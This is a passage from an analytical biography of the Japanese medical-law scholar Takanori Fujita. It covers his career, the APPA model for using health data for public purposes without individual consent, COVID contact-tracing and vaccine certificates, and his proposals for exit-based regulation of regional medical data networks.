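# Takanori Fujita: medicine, law and the governance of health data and AI in Japan

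## Training in medicine and law, and the posts that followed

Takanori Fujita (藤田卓仙) is a Japanese scholar of medical law and health policy. He holds degrees in medicine and law from the University of Tokyo, and much of his research concerns what hospitals, researchers, companies and governments may do with people's health records. He is a senior fellow at the Tokyo Foundation, a private non-profit policy institute. Before that, he led the health-data project at the World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Japan (C4IR Japan), a technology-policy body that opened in Tokyo in 2018.

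Fujita came to artificial intelligence through his work on health data. A program that estimates the severity of a patient's depression from a voice recording must be trained on recordings of patients, so someone has to decide whose recordings it may use, for what purpose and with whose permission. These are questions of privacy law, but they are hard to answer well without knowing how clinics gather information and how researchers use it. Fujita already had a research grant on medical privacy when he joined a machine-learning project in psychiatry in the mid-2010s, and the rules for medical AI soon became one of his research subjects.

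### Medicine, then law

The fullest record of Fujita's career is a CV slide in his July 2023 presentation, *ヘルスケアDXに関するグローバルの動向とELSI* ("Global trends in healthcare digitisation and their ethical, legal and social issues") (藤田, 2023). He graduated from the University of Tokyo's medical faculty in 2006 and then became a research student in a genetics department at Kyoto University's graduate school of medicine. A research student (研究生) in Japan works under a professor without enrolling for a degree. The publications on the Tokyo Foundation's *Takanori Fujita* profile page, last updated in August 2025, all concern patients, data or policy, except for a 2017 laboratory biology paper on a protein that mammalian cells make in the cold. That work may date from his time in Kyoto.

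In 2007 he became a researcher at the Health and Global Policy Institute (日本医療政策機構), a non-profit think tank in Tokyo. A year later he returned to the University of Tokyo to enter its graduate programme for future legal professionals. Japan introduced such programmes in 2004, with a three-year course for people whose first degree is in another subject. Fujita finished in 2011. His World Economic Forum author page credits him with an M.D. and a J.D.

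Fujita has degrees in medicine and law, but his CVs list no clinical post and no admission to the bar. The first job they list after law school is a research post at Keio University's medical school in Tokyo, where he started as a "specially appointed" researcher in 2011 and became a specially appointed assistant professor in 2012.

That phrase (特任, *tokunin*) appears in most of his later titles. Japanese universities use it for academics they hire outside the permanent staff, usually for a fixed term and often with money from a particular project or sponsor. The post can be part-time, and one person can hold several. In July 2023 Fujita was a specially appointed associate professor at Keio, Nagoya University and Kanagawa University of Human Services, and a visiting associate professor at Kobe University, as well as a fellow at the Tokyo Foundation. Such a title is therefore poor evidence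 of where he mainly worked.

In 2015 he moved to Nagoya University as an associate professor, while keeping a visiting post at Keio. He held an endowed chair in healthcare innovation at the graduate school of economics. In Japan, a donor pays for such a post for a set period, and Aica Kogyo, a maker of building materials, paid for his. In 2017 he went to the policy research institute of the National Center for Global Health and Medicine, a state hospital and research centre in Tokyo.

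### From genomes to medical AI

By then he had begun to win research grants in his own name. His page in the grant database of Japan's National Institute of Informatics lists eight government-funded projects, four of which he led.

The earliest of those four ran from 2014 to 2015 and dealt with privacy in large medical datasets, including genomic data. The relevant law was the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), Japan's general privacy law, which governs how organisations collect, use and share information about identifiable people. Parliament revised the act in 2015, while the grant was running. Genomes were an awkward case for the act because a genome can identify a person, reveals information about relatives who have not consented, and cannot be changed after a leak.

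Fujita and several co-authors published an article that year on how the law should protect such data. They returned to the subject in 2018, after the revision had brought some genomic data under the act, and in their title described "protection of wider range of genomic data" as the next challenge. So his early work did not argue only for looser rules. The title of a 2015 conference talk translates as "A personal data policy for chasing two hares", after the proverb that whoever chases two hares catches neither. The hares are presumably the protection of data and its use.

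His grants also list the "2,000 laws problem" as a keyword. Until a later reform, the APPI covered private organisations, while national bodies and each local government followed their own rules. A study that pooled records from a private clinic, a national university hospital and a city hospital could therefore fall under three sets of rules, even if the records concerned the same patient and illness. Such problems made medical data law a specialism and explain why a medical school might want a lawyer on its staff.

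Fujita's work on AI began with a grant-funded project led by Taishiro Kishimoto, a psychiatrist at Keio, on whose team he served. Psychiatrists mostly judge the severity of depression by interview. The project, which ran from 2015 to 2017, sought to measure psychiatric symptoms from behaviour and physiology, using facial expressions, speech and machine learning. According to NII records, the grant supported a 2017 article on AI in psychiatric practice that Fujita wrote with Kishimoto and Masahiro Hashimoto. It also supported a talk Fujita gave that year at RIKEN, the national research institute, on policy for medical AI and the ethical, legal and social issues around it. The talk is among the earliest items in his grant record on the governance of medical AI as a topic in itself.

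Fujita received two grants of his own in 2017. One ran until 2019 and continued the work on law and medical big data. The other ran until 2020, in the funding category "The Information Society and Trust", and concerned how to bring medical AI built on such data into use. It paid for technical papers on detecting depression from speech and movement, and for studies of whether doctors and the public trust medical AI. Unlike most people who write about the rules for medical AI, Fujita has also co-authored papers about building it, though the grant record does not show which parts of the technical work were his.

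His current grant runs from 2025 to 2027, and its title begins "Rethinking Consent and the Public Interest" and goes on to medical data platforms in the era of generative AI. His 2014 project was about how to protect a new and sensitive kind of data while allowing its use. In the current one, he questions individual consent, which privacy law has relied on most heavily. The title states only an intention, though, and the project has more than a year left.

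A set of books on dementia helps to explain the doubt. Fujita produced three volumes with Shoichi Ogano, a scholar of civil law, and Jin Narumoto, a psychiatrist: *Dementia and Civil Law* (認知症と民法) and *Dementia and Medicine* (認知症と医療) in 2018, and *Dementia and Information* (認知症と情報) in 2019. The order of the three names changes from book to book, and Fujita's comes first on the volume about information. (A speaker profile in the 運輸総合研究所's *第7２回運輸政策セミナー*, a transport-policy seminar of June 2021, dates the medical volume to 2020, but the grant database and a later profile both have 2018.)

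Consent protects people who can understand what they are agreeing to, and a patient with advanced dementia may not be able to. If researchers leave out that patient's records, they learn less about the disease that took away the capacity to agree. In a December 2021 talk, *ワクチンデジタル証明書の本当の意味* ("The real meaning of digital vaccine certificates"), Fujita (藤田, 2021) proposed that the form of a decision should depend on its importance and complexity, the person's capacity, and the help available from family, proxies or even AI. Individual consent would then be one option alongside social agreement and decision by a proxy.

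He also had some experience in deciding who gets data. From 2016 to 2020 he sat on a health ministry panel on the release of data from insurance claims, the bills that hospitals and clinics send to Japan's public insurers. In 2018 he joined the ethics committee of the Japanese Orthopaedic Association and several company ethics committees, including those of Canon Medical Systems, which makes scanners, and MICIN, a digital-health firm whose committee he chaired. Such committees review studies before they begin, and much of their work is judging whether a proposed use of patients' data is justified. The work also gave him standing ties to companies that depend on such data, which are relevant when assessing his later proposals.

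### C4IR Japan

The World Economic Forum, the Geneva-based organisation behind the annual Davos meeting, founded the centre he joined in 2018 with Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Asia Pacific Initiative, a Tokyo think tank. They announced the plan in January of that year. The Forum uses "Fourth Industrial Revolution" to mean the changes that AI, connected devices and related technologies bring, and it had opened its first centre under that name in San Francisco in 2017. The Asia Pacific Initiative's *Establishment of “World Economic Forum Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Japan”* (2018) gave the centre's purpose as overcoming a "governance gap" between new technologies and the rules for them, and between the rules of different countries. Healthcare was one of its subjects from the start.

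C4IR Japan, the first such centre outside the United States, opened on 2 July 2018. According to the World Economic Forum's *Japan to Take Lead in Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018), its first partners were Hitachi, Horiba, Mitsubishi Chemical, Salesforce, Sompo and Suntory, and it would begin with self-driving transport, data policy and precision medicine (treatment fitted to the individual patient).

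Chizuru Suga, the first head of the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Japan, came from METI, where she had seen financial regulators fall behind new technology and then found the same problem in transport and healthcare. She blamed Japan's practice of regulating each industry under its own statute. In the World Economic Forum's *Five Years of the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Japan* (2023), she compares the centre to a "skunk works", a small unit that a company keeps outside its normal hierarchy to experiment. The centre could propose rules but not make them. Its teams held discussions among officials, companies and academics, published white papers, and took the results to ministries, city governments and international meetings.

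The World Economic Forum lists fifteen full-time staff at the centre over the five years and more than fifty fellows, most of them on loan from partner companies and some from ministries. The drug company Takeda supplied eight fellows and its competitor Eisai four. Drug companies have an obvious interest in easier access to health records. The list does not link fellows to projects, so it does not show how much these firms influenced the health project, but future users of data did help to draft the centre's proposals about its use.

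Fujita joined the centre's work almost by accident. He recalls in the same volume that he attended its August 2018 series of discussions on healthcare as a member of the audience, and that the organisers unexpectedly asked him to go on stage and talk about the governance of health data. Suga says she used those early discussions to look for people who could lead her teams. The healthcare data project began later that year, and Fujita led it with Seiichiro Yamamoto until 2021. Its main product was Authorized Public Purpose Access (APPA), a model for opening data to agreed public purposes without relying only on individual consent. Keio made Fujita a specially appointed lecturer in 2018 and an associate professor in 2021. During the pandemic he served on the government's expert panel for Japan's contact-tracing app.

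### The Tokyo Foundation and some disputed dates

The date Fujita joined the Tokyo Foundation is less clear than his profiles suggest. The foundation and SSK's *医療データ・AIを中心とした医療・ヘルスケア業界の課題と展望* (2026), which announces a seminar he was to give in October 2026, both give the year as 2024. Yet he signed the vaccine-certificate slides of 17 December 2021 as a senior fellow of the foundation. The title was not an error, because on the closing slide he promises to follow international developments through the foundation's research group.

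He must have started in the second half of 2021, since the transport seminar's profile from that June does not mention the foundation. The timing makes sense because the institute, which dates from 1997, overhauled its research organisation in October 2021, according to a brochure published under its name at the time, 東京財団政策研究所 (2022). The terms of his fellowship probably changed in 2024, perhaps when it became his main job, but neither profile includes an explanation.

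It is also unclear when he left C4IR Japan. In June 2023 the World Economic Forum still listed him among the full-time staff as project lead, with no end date, although it gave one for Yamamoto. About five weeks later, on 12 July, he left the centre off the title slide of his talk, but this proves little because he had also left it off in December 2021, when he was certainly still there. He also signed without it in March 2024 in *ポストコロナを見据えたヘルスシステム・イノベーションに関する研究 提言書* (Sato (佐藤), Fujita (藤田) and colleagues, 2024), the foundation's proposals for the health system after COVID-19. He most likely left in the summer of 2023 or soon after. The centre itself seems to have left the network since then, as the map of centres in the World Economic Forum's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2024–2025 Impact Report* (2026) shows none in Japan.

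The foundation's August 2025 profile lists the Keio associate professorship first among his current posts, while SSK lists it among the posts he held before 2024. SSK's version cannot be quite right, because he signed with the Keio title in March 2024. The grant database gives his Keio position for 2022 to 2023 as "collaborative researcher", but it takes affiliations from project paperwork and may reflect only his role in one project. He most likely left Keio between March 2024 and October 2026.

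Fujita is now a visiting researcher at Kanagawa University of Human Services, which hosts the grant on consent and generative AI. By the autumn of 2026 he also held specially appointed associate professorships at Nagoya and Yokohama City University. At the Tokyo Foundation, he has worked on *Talent development for local healthcare DX*, a programme on digital healthcare outside the big cities that ran until 2025, and he now leads TRIAD, the foundation's project on trust in data governance.

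## Health data for public purposes: his work at the World Economic Forum centre

In his main proposal at C4IR Japan, Fujita set out when someone may use a patient's records without that patient's permission, a question he had studied since 2014. Japanese privacy law already had rules on this, and his early research examined where they failed.

### Genomes and the 2015 revision of the privacy law

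The APPI took full effect in April 2005. When a commuter train derailed on the Fukuchiyama line near Osaka on 25 April, some hospitals refused to name their injured patients because they considered the names personal information. In 2013 the railway company JR East faced an outcry after selling travel records from its Suica fare cards to Hitachi, even though the records were anonymous. *医療情報学における個人情報保護法改正の影響* ("The effect of the privacy law revision on medical informatics"; Kuroda, Saito and colleagues, 2016) uses both cases to explain why Parliament revised the act in 2015.

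The revision allowed organisations, under new conditions, to pass on "anonymously processed information", meaning records altered to hide whose they are. But it also created a category of sensitive information that includes medical history, and restricted collecting or sharing it without consent. Okada explains in *Japan is easing restrictions on medical data under two key laws* that organisations cannot share such information on an opt-out basis, where silence counts as agreement. With a few exceptions, they need explicit consent beforehand.

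Genomes were hard to classify under this scheme. In *改正個人情報保護法におけるゲノムデータ等の取扱いについて* ("On the handling of genome data under the revised act"), a health ministry task force separated "genome data", the bare sequence written as a string of letters, from "genome information", the sequence with an interpretation of its meaning. Two new categories in the revised act might apply, one for codes that identify a person from a bodily feature and one for sensitive facts such as illness. A bare sequence seems to fit the first, while an interpreted one may belong in both.

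Fujita and his co-authors joined the debate in April 2015, five months before the revision was completed, with *How should the legal framework … be formulated?*, a two-page article on protecting human genomic data. *個人の遺伝情報の保護における国レベルでのルール形成に向けた試論* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and colleagues, 2015), a longer article in Japanese with Fujita as fourth author, considers how Japan might make national rules for genetic information. He and his colleagues were worried about too little use of this information as well as too little protection. They observed that Japan had been among the leaders in genome research since the 1990s and had collected a great many samples, yet the results mostly stayed inside research institutes and hospitals and seldom reached the public as services.

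In the final report on his 2014–2015 grant, Fujita (藤田) wrote that medical data differs from other data in what it is about, how people come to collect it, and how others then use it. He found unsolved problems under the revised act with anonymising the data, stating its purpose when collecting it, and obtaining consent. A hospital taking blood to treat a patient, for example, cannot state the purpose of a study that a researcher will think of ten years later. He concluded that Japan probably needed a separate law for medical information.

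### What APPA proposes

The health-data project at C4IR Japan started with diseases of old age, especially dementia. Its team presented its model, Authorized Public Purpose Access (APPA), at a Forum meeting in July 2019 and published it on 17 January 2020 in the World Economic Forum's *APPA* (2020). Thirteen days later, the World Health Organization declared the new coronavirus an international emergency. Fujita has since written that the team did not design the model with COVID-19 in mind but the pandemic changed its meaning.

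Both white papers are institutional works. Fujita led the project behind the first and presented its proposal to a drug-industry forum in Tokyo that February. The second, the World Economic Forum's *Resetting Data Governance* (2021), has five lead authors: Fujita, his co-lead Seiichiro Yamamoto, the project fellows Yusuke Inoue and Masako Okamoto, and Takafumi Ochiai, a lawyer whose firm also lists him as a contributor to the first paper (Atsumi & Sakai, 2020). Okamoto was on loan from the drug company Mitsubishi Tanabe, a likely user of the data.

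Under APPA, deciding whether to open data for a public purpose means weighing the individual's rights, the interests of the data holder (such as a hospital, insurer or phone company) and the public interest. According to the first paper, most existing systems favour one of these at the expense of the others, so society loses much of the data's value.

Much of the 2021 paper's argument is about the weaknesses of consent, which are not limited to patients with dementia. Healthy adults often do not understand what they are signing, and they read less carefully as they receive more forms. Asking everyone also takes time and money, which leaves researchers with less data. The paper does not propose abolishing consent, but in its view consent is one way to prevent misuse, and other ways may work better in some cases.

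In its place, or alongside it, the paper puts three principles, which a reviewer applies in order:

1. **True public interest.** The user must state a specific benefit, show that it is achievable, and show that it really requires this data in this form.
2. **Reasonable means.** The user must take no more data than necessary, keep it secure, disclose the methods and say who is responsible if something goes wrong. Data subjects keep access to their data and may challenge its use.
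3. **Social agreement.** The people affected, including those who stand to lose, must have had a part in an open process. Unanimity is not required.

A flow chart shows where these principles apply. If the data contains nothing personal, or the people concerned have given proper consent, there is little need for APPA, though the paper warns that companies and states are not free to do as they please even with anonymised data. The next step is a whitelist of approved uses, including those that a statute already permits. For any other use, the applicant has to meet the APPA criteria, and an authorised third party, such as a research ethics board or a privacy commission, reviews the case.

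The paper offers three possibilities for that third party. International bodies such as the WHO could review data use in a global pandemic. A state could set up an authority by law, as Finland did with Findata, which issues permits for the secondary use of health records. The last option, which the paper calls "agile governance", is industry standards with some legal backing and automated compliance checks. The paper also suggests automating decisions as far as possible to reduce the reviewers' workload, provided that anyone disadvantaged by a decision can object.

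Fujita's February 2020 talk was narrower. According to the JPMA News Letter's *「2020 ライフサイエンス知財フォーラム」を開催* (2020), he gave disasters and pandemics as the situations for access without consent, with a third-party committee to strike the balance. He called his idea of adding proxies and social agreement to individual consent "Informed Consent 2.0". By December 2021 his slides listed cancer registries as a working example of APPA and suggested extending it to registries for other diseases and to monitoring drugs after they go on sale. They also suggested using it in child protection, where a doctor or teacher who suspects abuse could alert the local authority. Another suggestion was to combine medical records with data on walking, meals and shopping to develop healthcare services. This is much harder to justify as a public purpose, since the benefit may go mainly to the company selling the service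 and its customers.

### Data flows and trust

APPA is also part of a larger Japanese project, Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT), which the prime minister, Shinzo Abe, proposed at Davos in January 2019. DFFT is the idea that data should cross borders freely among countries that trust one another's safeguards. C4IR Japan helped to develop the policy. The Living Library's *Data Free Flow with Trust* repeats the Forum's later description of it as an "umbrella concept", and the name does not specify what trust consists of.

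The World Economic Forum's *Rebuilding Trust and Governance*, which the centre published in March 2021, tried to define trust, trustworthiness and governance. For example, a patient trusts a researcher if the patient expects the researcher to do a certain thing with a certain aim. The researcher is trustworthy if there is evidence that they always or often do it. Governance is the work of a further party who makes the researcher reliable. Since the patient has to trust that party as well, somebody else must oversee them.

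The second APPA paper, published a month later, applies these letters to health data. X is both the patient and the hospital that holds the record, Y is the user, Z is the analysis and V is the agreed public purpose. A reviewer can use the APPA criteria to decide whether V is proper, whether Z is acceptable and what evidence to ask for. The scheme usefully separates a patient's feeling of trust from the facts that would justify it, because patients can trust a researcher who is popular but careless.

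### A vaccine study under the criteria

The 2021 paper applies the criteria to a deliberately awkward case. A company wants to study whether "nudges", small prompts that steer people without forcing them, lead more people to get vaccinated, and it needs data on how those people behave. A conventional ethics committee would mostly check whether the company had explained the study, obtained consent and anonymised the data. But people who know they are about to be nudged may act differently, so asking for consent first could spoil the result.

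An APPA reviewer first considers the purpose. Scientists have verified that the vaccines are safe and effective, so raising the vaccination rate should bring some public benefit, but the vaccines can have side effects and some citizens do not want them. The paper leaves the medical question to other experts, and a reviewer who doubted their answer would have to stop the review here. The company must also explain why it needs this data. One reason is that asking for consent beforehand would affect the experiment.

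The paper next considers the means. Full anonymisation would protect participants, but it might also prevent a government from giving more precise support to the people who need it. The paper therefore calls for standards for when researchers may analyse such data without anonymising it. Under other items on its checklist, the company would have to show that it was not exploiting a stronger bargaining position and that it had a system for dealing with misuse.

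The last of these is social agreement. Where it exists, the paper suggests a compromise in which the company may collect the data first and ask participants for consent before analysing it. A participant who refuses at that point has already taken part in the experiment, but the company may not analyse their results.

The paper reaches no verdict on the study. It acknowledges that the framework does not settle every concern and, elsewhere, that it has no general method for reconciling rights and interests when they conflict. The example depends mostly on social agreement, the least defined of the three principles. A poll, a statute or a meeting of patient groups could each count as social agreement, and they might lead to different conclusions about the same study.

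### The contact-tracing app

The pandemic soon made these questions practical. *Answering key data governance questions raised by COVID-19*, a May 2020 World Economic Forum article listed on Fujita's author page, pointed out that many privacy laws allow exceptions in an emergency but are vague about who may use them and when, so officials had to improvise. Some Chinese cities required people to show a QR code indicating good health before entering a shop. Japan's health ministry circulated a voluntary questionnaire through the messaging app LINE, and more than 25 million of the app's 83 million users answered. The article recommended APPA as a reference tool for such choices, with each society setting its own priorities. In August, a second article listed on Fujita's author page applied APPA to contact-tracing apps.

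Fujita was a member of the Cabinet Secretariat's expert panel on COCOA, the app that Japan's health ministry released in June 2020. COCOA used Bluetooth, without tracking location, to record which phones had been close together, and it warned users if the owner of one of those phones later reported a positive test. The healthcare project's list of outputs for May 2020 includes an evaluation of the app's privacy and security. Apple and Google supplied the software COCOA depended on. According to the 2021 white paper, such companies control the data in practice even where they do not own it.

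COCOA collected little data, which protected its users but limited what health officials could learn from it. In *Public Attitudes Regarding Trade-offs Between the Functional Aspects of a Contact-Confirming App*, Bito, Hayashi and colleagues (2022), with Fujita as the third of four authors, used a one-time internet survey to ask how much resistance people would feel if the app did three more things: automatically enter anyone who tested positive into a ministry database, track location and send alerts based on it, and build a database of users' movements for infection control.

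The answers suggested that in a national emergency the Japanese public puts the benefit to public health above risks such as a leak of private data. *Survey of Citizens' Preferences for Combined Contact Tracing App Features* (2024), by the same group, summarizes the result this way and treats it as a hypothesis to test. The study used conjoint analysis, which estimates how much each feature matters from people's choices among combinations of features. Respondents ranked features by how much they would make them want to use the app.

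The caution is justified because people who say in a questionnaire that they would accept tracking have not had to give anything up, and an internet survey can miss people who are rarely online. The result is still relevant to APPA, since a survey is one of the few ways to measure social agreement before a government acts. But it cannot show that the objections of those who disagreed are unfounded, and according to the 2021 paper, a public purpose must respect the rights of minorities.

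*Assessing the Governance of Digital Contact Tracing in Response to COVID-19* compares several countries and finds a similar dilemma. One group of governments protected privacy but limited the public health benefit, while another collected the data it wanted with less transparency and accountability. The study concludes that both approaches were flawed and calls for a new one. APPA was an attempt at such an approach, though Japan's app, with its strict limits on data, was closer to the first group.

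In the centre's five-year review, Fujita wrote that his team had been "rather cautious about easy data use" and that Japan had been no more dynamic than other countries in its use of digital technology. He credited the country's better record on deaths to the efforts of its medical and health workers.

### Certificates and the Trusted Web

Vaccine certificates raised a different problem, because the patient holds the record and shows it to someone else. Fujita (藤田) gave his talk about them on 17 December 2021, three days before the Japanese government planned to launch its own digital version. Travellers had already used forged paper test results, and digital formats were multiplying. The European Union had one, several American states and parts of Canada shared another, and China and India each had their own. In his slides, Fujita called for an international standard that would let people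 manage their own data, make the data hard to forge, allow systems in different countries to read it, and let governments base policy on it.

He favoured the SMART Health Card, the format used in North America. A clinic or health authority puts the vaccination record into a QR code and adds a digital signature. An airline scans the code and checks the signature against a key the issuer has published. If anyone has altered the record, the check fails. The airline does not need to contact the clinic or search a central database.

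Fujita had some stake in the format he preferred. The slides promote several products of the Commons Project, a non-profit that used this format, and his team at C4IR Japan had worked with it. Still, the technical case for a signed, portable record does not depend on who makes it. A signature proves that a certificate is genuine, but it does not settle whether a restaurant should be allowed to turn away a customer without one. Fujita also said that Japan needed rules against discrimination and misuse.

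The Trusted Web extends the same idea beyond health. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Trusted Web White Paper ver3.0 Overview* describes a framework in which people and organisations control data about themselves and can verify both what they receive and who sent it, without relying too heavily on any one service. Fujita sat on the Cabinet Secretariat council for the plan. In January 2023 he and Daichi Iwata compared the Trusted Web with Web3, a movement to rebuild the internet around blockchains and user ownership, in the World Economic Forum's *How Japan's 'trusted web' could improve digital governance*. They argue that the Trusted Web shares some of Web3's democratic aims but puts verification first. They also criticise the existing internet's dependence on advertising, which they say has encouraged the misuse of personal information and concentrated wealth in a few very large companies.

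### The objection to access without consent

The most serious objection to models like APPA is that governments rarely give back powers they take in an emergency. Human Rights Watch made this argument about pandemic surveillance in general, saying that surveillance usually goes too far, fails to meet its aims and, "once approved, often outlasts its justification" (reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Covid-19 apps pose serious human rights risks*). If that is right, a careful review at the start is not enough, because the harm comes later, when the original purpose no longer applies but the database remains. Access Now, in *COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps*, calls for a stricter test at the outset, requiring any interference with privacy to be necessary and proportionate to its aim.

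The 2021 white paper anticipates some of this. It denies that APPA is a "backdoor" around consent and says that access without consent is acceptable only for specific purposes authorised by a democratic process. Whoever uses the data must prove that the access is necessary, and outsiders must always be free to criticise that claim. The paper also responds that an organisation can use a consent form that nobody reads to escape its duties to the people who signed it.

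This is a good answer to Access Now, whose test is close to the paper's own criteria, but a weaker one to Human Rights Watch. The paper calls for continuing scrutiny and for monitoring whether the three interests stay in balance, but none of its criteria requires an end date for access, which would have been simple to add, or the deletion of data once the purpose is met. A project could pass every test in its first year and still be running in its tenth for reasons nobody had agreed to.

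Japanese law has meanwhile moved towards more access to data. In the five-year review, the World Economic Forum counts two changes as examples of APPA in practice: wider public-purpose use of the national health insurance database from October 2020, and a 2023 amendment to the Next Generation Healthcare Infrastructure Act. That Act is a special statute on medical data, of the general kind Fujita had called for after his first grant. The centre's use of the APPA label is not evidence that legislators took the idea from the white papers. In April 2026 the Cabinet approved a further bill to amend the APPI. The International Bar Association's *Japan's 2025–2026 reforms of health data, AI and clinical research* describes a proposed exception that would let organisations obtain and pass on some publicly available sensitive information without consent if they use it only for statistics or similar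 general analysis. They would have to disclose publicly what the statistics contain and sign a written agreement with the recipient limiting its use of the data.

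## Exit-based regulation: controlling how data is used

The APPA papers dealt mostly with the decision to open data. At the Tokyo Foundation, Fujita turned to what happens after that decision and distinguished two kinds of regulation. Entry-based regulation (入口規制) controls data when someone collects or shares it, mainly through the consent of the person the data is about. Exit-based regulation (出口規制) controls data when people use it, by monitoring and managing what they do with it.

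The word "exit" is slightly misleading, because much of the checking happens before anyone uses the data. For example, an ethics committee that reviews a study in advance is part of exit-based regulation, because it judges how the data will be used and not only whether the patient consented.

Fujita (藤田) spoke about control at the "exit" in a talk in Nagasaki in July 2023, then developed the idea in two reports, each written with five colleagues. The first appeared in March 2024. The second, written with Kubota (窪田) and others, is *地域に根ざした医療DXの実装に向けた人材開発に関する政策提言* ("Policy proposals on training people for locally rooted healthcare digitisation"). It describes a year of visits to towns and hospitals and makes proposals on law and staffing.

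### One record under two systems

Suppose an 80-year-old woman is treated for heart failure at a city hospital and then returns to her local doctor. The hospital and her doctor's clinic both belong to a regional medical information network, which lets members open one another's records. Japan has more than 200 such networks.

Under entry-based regulation, someone must explain the network to a patient and get her agreement before the clinic can see any of her shared records. If she refuses, or nobody has time to ask, her doctor works from whatever letter she brings. Government guidance already treats patients who seek treatment as having implicitly agreed to the sharing their treatment requires, but many networks ask anyway. In 2020 the health ministry circulated sample procedures. Almost all the networks in a later survey knew of them, but only about half used them. Fujita and colleagues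 suspect that some networks read the samples as requiring fresh consent, noted in the chart, at every visit.

Under exit-based regulation, her record becomes available without her signing a form. The network restricts access to people who are treating her and logs every time someone opens the file. Her doctor can check her medication, and an auditor can use the log to question a clerk who looks out of curiosity. If a university later wants her record for a study of heart failure, an outside committee examines the purpose and the risks before the researchers see it. Her protection therefore depends on whether somebody reads the log and whether the committee does its job.

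The two systems can also be combined. In March 2023 a government working group favoured letting hospitals send certain documents and test results to a national exchange service without asking the patient. The patient would then use the card reader in the clinic to consent to a doctor viewing them.

### The case against relying on consent

The argument starts with the burden on clinics, whose staff spend time explaining forms. Too few patients join, and the network becomes too small to sustain itself. In the March 2024 report, Fujita (藤田) and his co-authors add that patients have little reason to sign up when it mostly benefits other people.

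This is plausible, but consent is only part of the reason that networks fail. After the Board of Audit criticised idle systems in 2019, the health ministry surveyed 218 networks. In 59 of them only one institution was supplying records, and 79 had no income of their own. A network costs about ¥254 million to build on average and ¥12 million a year to run, and a shorter consent form would not cover those costs. One of thirteen networks that the ministry had once presented as leading examples closed in 2023, and another closed in 2024.

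The next premise, familiar from the APPA papers, is that consent often fails to protect the patient. The authors are more convincing here. They also argue that under Japan's APPI, an organisation can do almost anything with data once the person has agreed, so someone who carelessly accepts the terms of use gives up the law's main protection.

Like the APPA papers, they conclude that other safeguards should replace consent where they work better. They propose assessing the privacy risks of each project at the design stage, using techniques that limit what an analyst can see, and having outside boards review each use. Japan already has such boards for medical research and for the national database of insurance claims. They also point out that people can die when data goes unused.

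The conclusion follows only if the supervision works. The authors accept that a state could use the public interest as a pretext for excessive surveillance, and that review boards can be slow or make poor decisions. They expect to fix the boards' problems easily by sorting requests into types, but offer no evidence that this would improve a weak board's judgement. In the later report, Fujita and colleagues keep a role for consent, with an electronic system that would let patients choose how much of their data to share, but they insist that not every use should require permission.

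### Why the records should stay where they are

Both reports combine exit-based regulation with decentralised storage. In a decentralised system, each hospital keeps its own records, or patients carry theirs on their phones, rather than hospitals sending them all to one database.

If an ambulance takes the same woman to a hospital in another city, the doctor there queries a central index, which holds only her identifier and a list of the places that have her records. The system then requests the records from each place and shows them together on one screen. A thief who breaks into one hospital's system gets only that hospital's records. Hospitals can also join without replacing their software. Researchers can train a model at each site in turn and combine the results without moving the records.

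Fujita and colleagues acknowledge that centralised storage has considerable advantages. It lets users query the data in one step, makes common formats easier to impose and suits large studies. A decentralised search takes longer, and if one hospital's server does not respond, that part of the patient's history is missing.

Their most awkward concession is that a decentralised network is harder to supervise than a centralised one. A central operator can set one set of access rules and keep one audit log. In a decentralised network, compliance depends partly on contracts and the members' goodwill, and a hospital may keep data it should have deleted or withhold data it should share. Exit-based regulation relies on monitoring, so it would be easier to run on centralised storage, which the authors like less.

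They propose a compromise that is about 80% decentralised and 20% centralised, though they do not explain what the percentages measure. The central part would hold data that loses much of its value when scattered, such as rare disease registers. The system would log all access and let patients read the log, and outside auditors would publish their findings.

### What the team found in the regions

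The research programme behind the second report aimed to develop what the Tokyo Foundation calls a "decentralized data model with exit regulations". In fiscal 2024 the team visited places in seven prefectures and asked different questions in each. Two co-authors, Jota Maki and Masei Suda, help run the digital projects in Kibichuo and Chino, so their accounts are useful insider descriptions but not independent evaluations.

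On the island of Sado, where 42% of residents are elderly, the local network holds the records of about 17,000 people. Pharmacists use it to manage medication, and care managers use it to plan home care. The project owes much to one hospital director, and people there worried about running costs and who would take over from the director. Nagasaki's Ajisai Net, the best-known network in Japan, has operated since 2004. It has registered more than 160,000 people, about 13% of the prefecture's population, but fewer than a third of local practitioners have joined.

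Kibichuo is a mountain town of about 10,000 people in Okayama Prefecture, and the round trip to the university hospital takes more than two hours by car. Maki's team built a system, now used across the prefecture, that sends a pregnant woman's data ahead of the ambulance. It saved seven and a half minutes on average, although the report describes this in one place as transport time and in another as the time until surgery. The town also offers residents an app for their own health data. Explaining the app and its link to the government's portal to an older resident took about an hour and a half, which is a serious problem for any plan that expects patients to carry and manage their own records.

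The team interviewed staff at Shinshu University in Nagano Prefecture, where Chino is located, about the network the university runs. Their complaints included the difficulty of obtaining consent, which supports the argument's first premise. But the interview led to a proposal for a broader and simpler consent procedure, which is a milder remedy than doing without consent.

The summary of all the interviews describes the shortage of people as a worse bottleneck than technology. It also stresses money and the lack of successors, and does not mention consent.

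### Data doctors and new rules

This may be why so much of the second report is about staff. Japan will need about 10.7 million health and welfare workers in 2040, by the government's estimate, and may have only 9.7 million. Fujita and colleagues want about 17,000 physicians, roughly 5% of the national total, to become "data doctors" (データ担当医), who would lead the use of data and AI in their hospitals. They would also train about 5% of nurses and increase the number of certified medical information technicians from about 29,000 to at least 50,000 by 2040. Local governments would have 1,500 to 2,000 data officers. A region of 300,000 people would have a team of seven to ten.

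They estimate that training would cost ¥300,000 a person, or ¥15 billion for 50,000 people, and expect savings from more efficient care to cover it. The estimate leaves out the working time that doctors and nurses would lose to the courses.

On the legal side, they would let regional networks register patients without consent. Some databases run by medical societies, such as the national register of operations, could also operate without consent. Ethics boards or data access committees would assess each project's privacy risks, and residents would have a say in local schemes. They also suggest borrowing a method tried at the 2025 Osaka Expo, in which organisers state what value a project should create as well as what it puts at risk.

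The staffing targets cover people who would use data or help others use it, but not the reviewers or auditors on whom exit-based regulation depends.

### Where supervision could fail

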